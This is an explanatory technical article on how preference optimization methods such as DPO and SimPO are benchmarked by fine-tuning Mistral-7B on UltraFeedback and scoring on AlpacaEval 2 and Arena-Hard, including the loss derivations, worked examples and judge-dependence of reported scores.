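# Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback as the Standard Test for Preference Optimization Methods

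## Preference data, DPO and SimPO

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled to show which response is better. Training raises the model's probability of producing the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method known as DPO, and researchers have since published many variants. Since 2024, many of them have tested their variants in nearly the same way. They fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, train it with the new method on a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and score the result on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a stronger language model compares answers. DPO is the usual baseline. Whether a higher score means a better method depends on how precise the benchmarks are and how carefully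 the researchers tuned DPO, and both are hard to judge without knowing what the data look like and what the loss functions compute.

### From a base model to preference training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, such as the original Mistral-7B. A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may answer it or write more questions.

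The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the same training objective but uses prompts paired with good responses, so the model learns to imitate those responses. Good responses are expensive to write, though, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A preference pair records such a judgment as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

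Before DPO, the standard way to use these pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes the traditional order as pretraining, then SFT, then RLHF. In the last stage, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then let the language model generate responses and adjust it toward those with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Generating the responses is slow, and the training is often unstable. DPO keeps the first two stages and replaces the third with a single loss function on a fixed set of pairs.

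The SFT stage matters a lot, but it is easy to overlook because every method in a comparison usually shares it. In *Zephyr*, the paper behind the chat model of that name, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran DPO directly on the Mistral-7B base model and found that the model learned nothing useful from the feedback.

### How UltraFeedback became a set of pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset without human raters. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied 20,000 of the prompts. To answer each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They included models of different sizes from the same family so that a family's writing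 style would not always go with good answers or always with bad ones. The models produced about 256,000 responses, averaging 305 tokens each.

GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses to a prompt together, along with written standards for each score, and had to give a reason for each rating. Cui and colleagues wanted the scores to be consistent within a prompt, which is what matters for making pairs.

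To have a language model judge another model's answers, researchers give it the prompt, one or more answers and instructions for judging. They use the score or preference it generates as a cheap substitute for a human rater's, but it reflects the judge model's biases.

Rafailov and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters on summaries of forum posts. When comparing DPO's summaries with those of an RLHF model, GPT-4 agreed with humans 67 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions, while humans agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. The wording had a larger effect on DPO's overall win rate, which was 47 percent when the instructions asked only which summary was better and 54 percent when they also asked which was more concise. Among human raters it was 58 percent. With the simpler wording, GPT-4 tended to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries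 than humans did.

UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, but DPO needs a pair with one response marked as preferred. The standard test uses the conversion method of Tunstall and colleagues, who averaged each response's scores, took the response with the highest mean as chosen, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked it at random instead of taking the lowest-scoring response because this made the pairs more varied and the training task harder.

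Suppose the four responses have mean scores of 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2. The first is chosen, and there is a one-in-three chance that the rejected response is the one at 4.5, which is nearly as good. The loss function treats this pair the same as a pair of 4.75 and 2, because the label records only which response scored higher. Averaging also discards the differences between aspects. *Helpful or Safe?*, an analysis of these binary labels, points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favor one of them. So "better" in this dataset means better by GPT-4's average over four aspects, none of which is safety as such.

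Both responses in these pairs come from other models, so Mistral-7B may assign either one a low probability. This matters for DPO because Rafailov and colleagues assumed pairs drawn from the SFT model. When such pairs were unavailable, they first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Tunstall and colleagues instead started DPO from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a separate set of synthetic dialogues.

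### The DPO loss

A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for all but very short responses, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is always negative. A log-probability of -190 for a 200-token response averages -0.95 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.39.

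DPO uses two copies of the model. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is trained, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. For a prompt $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$.

Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss from the objective of RLHF, which is to make the expected reward high while keeping the policy close to the reference model. A coefficient β sets the price of moving away, with distance measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any reward function $r$, the best policy has an exact form:

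$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted toward high reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. The way around it is to solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

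Now bring in the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that one response beats another to $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can supply, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of it, averaged over pairs:

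$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad d_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $d_w$ and $d_l$ are log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. Each is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's, and it measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's log-probability. The loss falls as $d_w$ increases relative to $d_l$. Computing the loss takes about four lines of code, and each training step runs both models on both responses, computes the loss and updates the policy.

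For a single pair, the gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is β times a response's log-ratio. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the weight is one half. The weight shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's $\hat r$ rises above the rejected one's.

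β controls how soon that happens. At β = 0.1 the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25 once the log-ratios differ by about 11. At β = 0.01 they have to differ by about 110. A small β therefore lets training push a pair much further apart before the pressure eases, and the policy can end up far from the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, puts the trade-off simply: with a large β the policy barely moves, and with a small one it can over-optimize.

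The learning rate scales every parameter update but, unlike β, does not affect which policy is optimal. The two still interact in practice, because a run covers the data only a few times and the policy may never get near the optimum that β defines. A rate that is too low leaves the policy close to where it started, while one that is too high can make it produce incoherent or repetitive text. Zephyr's DPO stage used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of the rate in its SFT stage.

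The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. Lambert, who co-authored Zephyr, reports seeing the chosen response's log-probability drift down in a DPO run on a small model.

### SimPO's two changes

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started from a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model generates text. DPO's training signal compares the policy with a reference model, but the finished model writes answers without one. They argued that generation is guided by something closer to the policy's average log-probability per token. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the pairs that DPO's own reward ranked correctly still had a lower average log-probability for the chosen response than for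 the rejected one.

Their loss uses that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \quad \text{where} \quad a_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Dividing by the number of tokens is called length normalization. Without this division or a reference model, a long response would nearly always score lower than a short one because its score sums more negative log-probabilities. When the chosen response was the longer one, training would have to inflate its probability to compensate. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes much of the effect of length, but Meng and colleagues found that some of it remained.

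SimPO also adds a target margin, γ. In DPO, the weight on a pair is one half when the rewards are equal. In SimPO, it is one half when the chosen response's reward is ahead by γ, so a pair already in the right order keeps a weight above one half until its lead reaches γ. The SimPO paper uses β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for the Mistral-7B base model. The chosen response then reaches the target when its average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 2.2 times as probable.

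SimPO drops the reference model, and Meng and colleagues measured about 20 percent less running time and 10 percent less memory than with an ordinary DPO implementation, though they noted that DPO can match the memory figure if the reference model is run separately. Dropping the reference model also removes the term that tied the policy to its starting point. They relied on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model from degenerating, and reported that it stayed reasonably close to the SFT model. They conceded that, in principle, a model could reach a low SimPO loss while its text got worse.

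### Five other methods

The same few rivals appear in most comparison tables.

- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, which is zero when the two log-ratios differ by exactly 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it can use pairs but does not need them.
- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) adds to the SFT loss a term comparing the odds of the two responses, with length normalization and no reference model.
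- CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) removes the reference model from DPO's loss and adds an SFT term on the chosen response.
- R-DPO adds a length term to DPO that weakens the push on a pair when the chosen response is the longer one.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, makes the most developed argument against DPO. When one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the result only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy under DPO then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer restrains the policy. This applies to UltraFeedback's binary pairs because each pair has only one verdict, so the preferred response always wins in the data, even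 if a second rater would have disagreed. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, which removes the incentive to keep widening it.

It is less clear how much this matters in a real training run. The authors tested the idea on toy problems with a handful of actions, and they acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the damage. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a weakness in IPO's target, which adds a constant to the reference model's gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the reference model strongly favored the rejected response, the policy can hit the target exactly and still give that response the higher probability.

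*RainbowPO* (2024), which writes many of these losses in a common form, notes that ORPO and CPO both drop the reference model and include an SFT term. ORPO differs from CPO in its length normalization and its use of odds. *ORPO* (2024) explains that it uses odds because they suppress the rejected response less severely, which matters when the model learns to answer and learns preferences in the same stage.

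Lambert, a practitioner, thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the base model and the data. The standard test would be one way to check this, since it holds both fixed.

### One pair through both losses

For example, a chosen response might have 200 tokens and the rejected one 100. Partway through training, the chosen response might have a log-probability of -190 under the policy and -200 under the reference model, while the rejected response has -105 under the policy and -100 under the reference model.

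For DPO, the chosen response has gained 10 in log-probability relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 5, a difference of 15. DPO multiplies this difference by β and applies the loss. SimPO doesn't use the reference figures. It compares the average log-probability per token, which is -190/200 = -0.95 for the chosen response and -105/100 = -1.05 for the rejected one, a difference of 0.10 in favor of the chosen response. SimPO multiplies this difference by β and subtracts γ.

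| Loss | β | γ | Value inside σ | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | none | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 0.01 | none | 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 2 | none | 2 × 15 = 30 | practically 0 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1.6 | 2 × 0.10 - 1.6 = -1.4 | 1.62 |
| SimPO | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 × 0.10 - 1.6 = -1.59 | 1.78 |

The same model, on the same pair, has a loss of 0.20 under DPO and 1.62 under SimPO. SimPO's higher loss does not mean its training is going worse, because the two losses start from different values. Before any training, DPO's loss on this pair is 0.69 at every β, while SimPO's is 1.78 with the settings from the paper. The two DPO rows with ordinary values of β differ because, as explained earlier, at 0.1 training has mostly finished separating the two responses, while at 0.01 it will keep pushing them apart almost as hard as at the start.

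With τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the difference is 5. This pair's difference is 15, so IPO would reduce it, while DPO would still increase it. CPO compares the raw log-probability sums, which are -190 for the chosen response and -105 for the rejected one. The rejected response therefore scores 85 higher, mostly because it is half as long.

The remaining two rows of the table show the effect of using one method's β in the other. With DPO at β = 2, the gradient from this pair is almost zero, and it would have become negligible long before the difference reached 15. SimPO at β = 0.1, with γ left at 1.6, could reach its margin only if the chosen response's average log-probability were 16 higher than the rejected response's. Its typical token would have to be about nine million times as probable as the rejected response's, which is impossible in practice.

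The β values of DPO and SimPO are not on the same scale, because DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens in a response and SimPO multiplies it by an average. Meng and colleagues accordingly searched β values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. A rough conversion is to divide SimPO's β by the response length, which gives the factor that multiplies the summed log-probability. For a response of 305 tokens, the average length in UltraFeedback, a SimPO β of 2 becomes about 0.007. That is smaller than any β in the DPO search, even though 2 is twenty times the usual DPO value of 0.1. The conversion ignores the reference model and the margin, so it can't be used to find the DPO β that would match a given SimPO run.

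## How the Zephyr and SimPO setup became standard

The standard test began as a recipe for a single chat model. Lambert recalls that after the DPO paper came out in May 2023, it took people until about the fall to find data and settings that worked, and that most open chat models at the time had gone through SFT only. In October 2023, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr-7B. They wanted to turn a small open model into a good assistant using only text and scores from other language models, with no human ratings.

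### The Zephyr recipe

The team picked Mistral-7B because it was then the strongest base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on the whole collection got capitalization wrong and prefaced answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when a user asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization and removed unhelpful dialogues, leaving about 200,000. Later papers use this cleaned version, called UltraChat-200k.

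For DPO they used the UltraFeedback pairs described earlier, with β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 32 pairs. They tried one to three epochs, or passes through the data. The released model was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. On the first version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is also the judge, it won 90.60 percent of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench and won 92.66 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

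A single epoch of DPO improved the SFT model only a little, raising MT-Bench from 6.64 to 7.00 and AlpacaEval from 85.65 to 86.07 percent. The AlpacaEval gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 1.2 points. Training for three epochs produced the better final scores. By then the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its chat scores had not fallen.

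Tunstall and colleagues used DPO as their only preference optimization method, so their work did not compare it with alternatives. They cautioned that GPT-4, when used as a judge, favors wordy answers and models that learned from its outputs. GPT-4 both scored their training responses and judged the finished model.

Hugging Face released the training code on November 10, 2023, in *The Alignment Handbook*, a collection of training recipes. Each recipe is one file with all the parameters of a run, so a researcher could repeat Zephyr's training or change only the loss function. Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page also has public SFT and DPO checkpoints (saved copies of a model after each stage) from January 2024. The SFT checkpoint is more useful for comparing methods because every method can start from it. Hugging Face released its own comparison of DPO, KTO and IPO that same month,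 so the recipe for one model was already becoming a way to test methods.

### What SimPO fixed and changed

Meng and colleagues built on the handbook's code for the SimPO paper, which appeared in May 2024. They compared nine methods in four settings.

| Setting | Starting model | Responses in the pairs | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat-200k | Existing ones in UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
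| Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat-200k | Existing ones in UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | The starting model's own | PairRM |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The starting model's own | PairRM |

The Base settings follow Zephyr, and Mistral-Base starts from Hugging Face's own SFT checkpoint. Their advantage is that anyone can inspect all the data behind the starting model. The Instruct settings start from chat models that Mistral and Meta had already trained to follow instructions. These models are stronger but more opaque, since neither company has disclosed the full training procedure. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the models had been through SFT alone or RLHF as well, so they call them SFT models for simplicity.

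In the Instruct settings, UltraFeedback supplies only the prompts. The starting model writes five responses to each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 so that they differ. PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, then scores all five. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, which Zephyr's recipe instead picks at random. Earlier work had repeated this cycle several times with the updated model, but Meng and colleagues ran it once.

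Generating the pairs this way avoids the Base settings' reliance on other models' text. Each model generates its own responses, so the two Instruct settings have different training data, and PairRM's scores determine which response counts as better. A method could do well in Mistral-Base and badly in Mistral-Instruct for any of these reasons, or because the starting models differ.

Meng and colleagues also changed the training schedule. After preliminary runs with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs, they settled on a batch size of 128 and one epoch for every method, but tuned the learning rate and settings such as β separately for each. With about 61,000 pairs, this schedule gives roughly 480 updates, compared with about 5,700 for Zephyr's three epochs at a batch size of 32. The DPO baseline in a SimPO-style table is therefore a different run from the one that produced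 Zephyr, with about a twelfth as many updates, each using four times as many pairs.

The benchmarks had to change because the first AlpacaEval had become too easy. In Zephyr's ablation, the SFT model alone won 85.65 percent of the time against text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval 2 keeps the 805 prompts but uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and the Mistral-Base SFT model won 6.2 percent of the time against it. Meng and colleagues added Arena-Hard v0.1, which has 500 technical prompts and an older GPT-4 as the baseline. They also kept MT-Bench but found that its scores barely differed between methods, and several later papers leave it out of their main results.

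They called on other researchers to "adopt these settings for better and fairer comparisons". They argued that earlier work might have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported baselines that were weaker than necessary. They had released the code, trained models and generated datasets, so other researchers could use the same settings.

### What later papers kept

Papers from 2026 show how widely the setup spread and how loosely people apply it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses DPO on pairs whose scores clearly differ and SFT on the chosen response when the scores are close. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2026) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) replaces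 SimPO's average log-probability with a measure of how evenly a response spreads its information. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han et al., 2026) adjusts β during training to keep DPO's gradient from fading.

Five more papers from the second half of the year or just before it used parts of the same setup. *S-SPPO* (2026) modifies a method in which a model trains against its own earlier versions, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to DPO. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) is about selecting pairs on which several evaluators agree. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization, another preference method, and *Ultra-DPO* (2026) treats alignment as a semi-supervised task.

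| Paper | Month in 2026 | Mistral-7B model | Main differences from SimPO's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | February | Base | GPT-4.1 as judge; Qwen2.5-7B added |
| *S-SPPO* | June | Instruct v0.2 | Three rounds of training |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | June | None | Llama-3 and Gemma-2 only |
| Xiao and colleagues | July | Base | No Mistral-Instruct; Gemma-2 added |
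| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | July | Instruct v0.2 | 10,000 pairs; LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights; newer judges |
| Li and Xu | October | Instruct v0.2 | Llama-3's responses used to train Mistral; Llama-3.3 70B as main judge |
| Qu and colleagues | October | None | Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B; no Arena-Hard |
| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | November | Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o as main annotator; Llama 3.1 added |
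| *Ultra-DPO* | November | None | Qwen2.5-7B; GPT-5.2 named for AlpacaEval 2 |

The setup is therefore still in use in late 2026, though these examples don't show how common it is. Mistral has been easier to replace than UltraFeedback, since the three papers without a Mistral model all still train on UltraFeedback data. Papers that use the same model can also differ in how they train it. The main feature of the Mistral-Instruct setting is that the model learns from its own responses. Li and Xu trained the same Mistral-Instruct model as Meng and colleagues, but on responses written by Llama-3, because this dataset had given SimPO its best results on Llama-3. They acknowledge the mismatch and include the Mistral results only for reference.

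Xiao and colleagues were among the groups that followed the original setup most closely. They reused SimPO's datasets and hyperparameters and trained their own DPO and SimPO baselines. On Mistral-Base, they measured length-controlled win rates of 12.9 percent for DPO and 20.0 percent for SimPO, compared with 15.1 and 21.5 in the SimPO paper. The SFT model scored 5.3 percent, compared with 8.4. If both groups used the same public SFT checkpoint, as their descriptions suggest, the difference in SFT scores must come from how they generated or judged the answers. A gap of two or three points between results from different papers is therefore weak evidence about the methods.

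Other papers dropped the SimPO setup's individual tuning of each method more readily than its models, data or benchmarks, although the tuning was meant to make the comparison fair. Meng and colleagues had found that the best learning rate differs between methods. *Less Data, Better Alignment* uses a single learning rate for all its baselines, and Qu and colleagues took a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the SimPO protocol and kept it fixed across their experiments.

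### Why researchers like it

A training run takes little compute. Zephyr's took between 32 and 64 GPU-hours on A100s. Three years later, Qu and colleagues could finish a run on UltraFeedback in under two hours on four H200s, or less than eight GPU-hours. For a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, Meng and colleagues reported 16 hours on H100s. A university group can afford this much compute, and it doesn't need human raters or its own data.

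The bigger saving comes from reusing models that others have already trained. Pang and colleagues compared their method with nine others, and for most of these they downloaded the models that Meng and colleagues had released. When they moved to Qwen2.5-7B, for which no such checkpoints existed, they compared against only DPO and two stronger baselines, and said they had done their best to tune those two.

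Running someone else's method from scratch can also go wrong. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* searched only over learning rates for two of its baselines, SPPO and online DPO, and both scored below the untrained base model. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about either method from these runs, but this leaves the reader without a comparison. Using a published result from the method's developers, or from a group that tuned it, looks safer.

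Li and Xu took this furthest. They skipped the Base settings because instruct models had always scored higher in the SimPO paper, and they compared their method mainly with SimPO, arguing that this indirectly compared it with every method Meng and colleagues had included. That argument holds only if SimPO's lead over those methods is real and persists with the new dataset and judge. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* also compares against only a few methods, but it bases that choice more on its own experiments, in which several other DPO variants did not consistently beat SimPO and were often more sensitive to tuning.

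### What it costs

Mistral-7B was the best small base model of 2023, but by late 2026 it is old and weak. A method that improves it may do nothing for a model that already follows instructions well. Adding Llama-3 to the test helps only a little, since that model dates from 2024. UltraFeedback narrows the test further because, as Meng and colleagues note, it focuses mainly on helpfulness. They list safety and honesty among the issues their work leaves open.

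The data also come in more than one version. Meng and colleagues got much better results when they ranked the generated responses with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, so "Llama-3-Instruct" can now refer to either dataset. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 65.9 percent on the newer dataset in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, compared with 40.3 percent on the older one in the SimPO paper. Copying the older figure into a table of newer runs would make DPO look about 25 points worse than it is.

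Copied scores are also a problem because they depend on the judge. Pang and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 to save money. When they used it to re-evaluate the released checkpoints, the scores fell sharply. On length-controlled win rate, the Mistral-Base DPO model dropped from 15.1 to 5.1 percent and the SimPO model from 21.5 to 4.3 percent, which put SimPO behind DPO. Their own method came first with 7.7 percent, which is lower than the 8.4 percent that the SimPO paper reported for the SFT model before any preference training. The ranking within each paper's table may still be meaningful, but scores from the two tables are not comparable.

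Changing the judge can also reverse a close result. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Li and Xu's method had a length-controlled win rate of 49.0 percent on Llama-3-Instruct, and their reproduction of SimPO had 51.9 percent. With Llama-3.3 70B as the judge, their method had 63.2 percent and SimPO had 60.8. They estimate the error from training and evaluation at about 2.5 points and call the methods comparable, which seems fair. They wanted to use GPT-4 as the judge in more experiments but lacked the time and token quota.

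Returning to the original judge has since become harder. Qu and colleagues left out Arena-Hard because OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that earlier papers used. They first tried GPT-4.1 as the judge on SimPO's released Llama-3-Base models, and every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model. SFT scored 26.4 percent, SimPO 20.1 and DPO 16.3, whereas the SimPO paper had reported 3.3, 23.4 and 15.9 respectively. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer set of prompts, SFT's relative lead was even larger, at 9.2 percent against 1.8 for SimPO.

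The new judge does not explain this reversal, because Pang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard v0.1. They got 20.2 percent for the Llama-3-Base SimPO model, almost the same as Qu and colleagues, but only 3.9 percent for the SFT model. The two evaluations therefore disagree mostly about the SFT model. Something else must differ between them, such as the exact checkpoint, how the model generated its answers or the scoring procedure, but the published descriptions do not show which. AlpacaEval 2 has the same problem, because the SimPO paper used the retired GPT-4 Turbo version as its judge there too. *Ultra-DPO* reports a SimPO score above 70 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5.2, which cannot usefully be compared with SimPO's 21.5 percent on Mistral-Base.

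### The shift toward reinforcement learning

While these papers kept refining losses for fixed sets of pairs, much of the field's attention shifted to other topics. Lambert compares the excitement around DPO methods in 2024 with that around reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. Reinforcement learning trains on newly generated responses, so it is not limited to what a dataset contains. Lambert thinks this gives it a somewhat higher ceiling but requires more engineering.

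DPO is still used in longer training pipelines. Lambert cites Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025 whose developers applied DPO to reasoning traces after SFT. Liquid AI trained its LFM2 model with a length-normalized form of DPO, using data partly generated during the process, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to run something with higher peak performance. This is one practitioner's impression, not a finding based on a count of papers or training runs.

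## What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can distinguish

Papers that use the standard test often rank methods on differences of a few percentage points in win rate. A gap that small can come from the methods, the choice of prompts, or the judge's bias toward features that have little to do with quality. How well a benchmark separates these causes depends mostly on how it scores answers.

### How AlpacaEval 2 scores a model

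AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo judges the tested model's answer against its own. The order of the two answers is random because judges can favor whichever comes first.

The judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, so a near tie counts as about half a win. The raw win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model that the judge rates exactly as good as the opponent would score 50.

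If GPT-4 Turbo rates responses in its own style more highly, every tested model scores lower, so a win rate of 20 percent is hard to interpret by itself. This bias matters less for comparing DPO with SimPO because the same judge scores both against the same opponent. But a method that happened to move Mistral closer to GPT-4's style would still gain from it.

Response length is a bigger problem. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted several models for more or less detail and scored them again. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers when prompted for as much detail as possible, and 22.9 percent when prompted to be concise. A lead of a few points in the raw win rate could therefore come from longer answers.

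### The length-controlled win rate

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\text{std}(\Delta\ell)}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline model and $x$ the instruction. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the overall difference in strength between the models. In the second, $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on this difference. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length has little effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for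 the baseline, and the $\psi$ values allow for models that do unusually well or badly on hard instructions.

To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average what is left:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \text{mean}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a strength term of -1.2 and a length coefficient φ of 0.8, and its answer to an average instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(-0.59), about 36 percent. Without the length term, it is σ(-1.2), about 23 percent. The 13-point difference is the regression's estimate of how much the extra length raised the chance of winning.

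Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty values once, from all the models then on the leaderboard, and reuse them. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores. A weak penalty on φ keeps the regression from attributing a model's poor results to length when its short answers are simply bad.

The correction worked well on the test with GPT-4 Turbo, whose score now ranged only from 41.9 percent for concise answers to 51.6 percent for detailed ones. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But if a training method makes answers longer by adding useful content, the correction may remove part of a real improvement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a fixed judge's verdicts vary, points out that the correction adjusts only the total score, not the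 individual verdicts.

The choice between raw and LC win rates can decide which method looks better. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, Meng and colleagues measured a raw win rate of 28.8 percent for CPO and 24.9 percent for DPO, but CPO's answers were about 80 percent longer. DPO had the higher LC win rate, at 26.8 percent compared with 23.8 percent for CPO.

### How Arena-Hard and MT-Bench work

Arena-Hard v0.1 uses fewer and harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics.

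GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are well-defined technical problems, and few are the greetings and simple factual questions that are common in real use.

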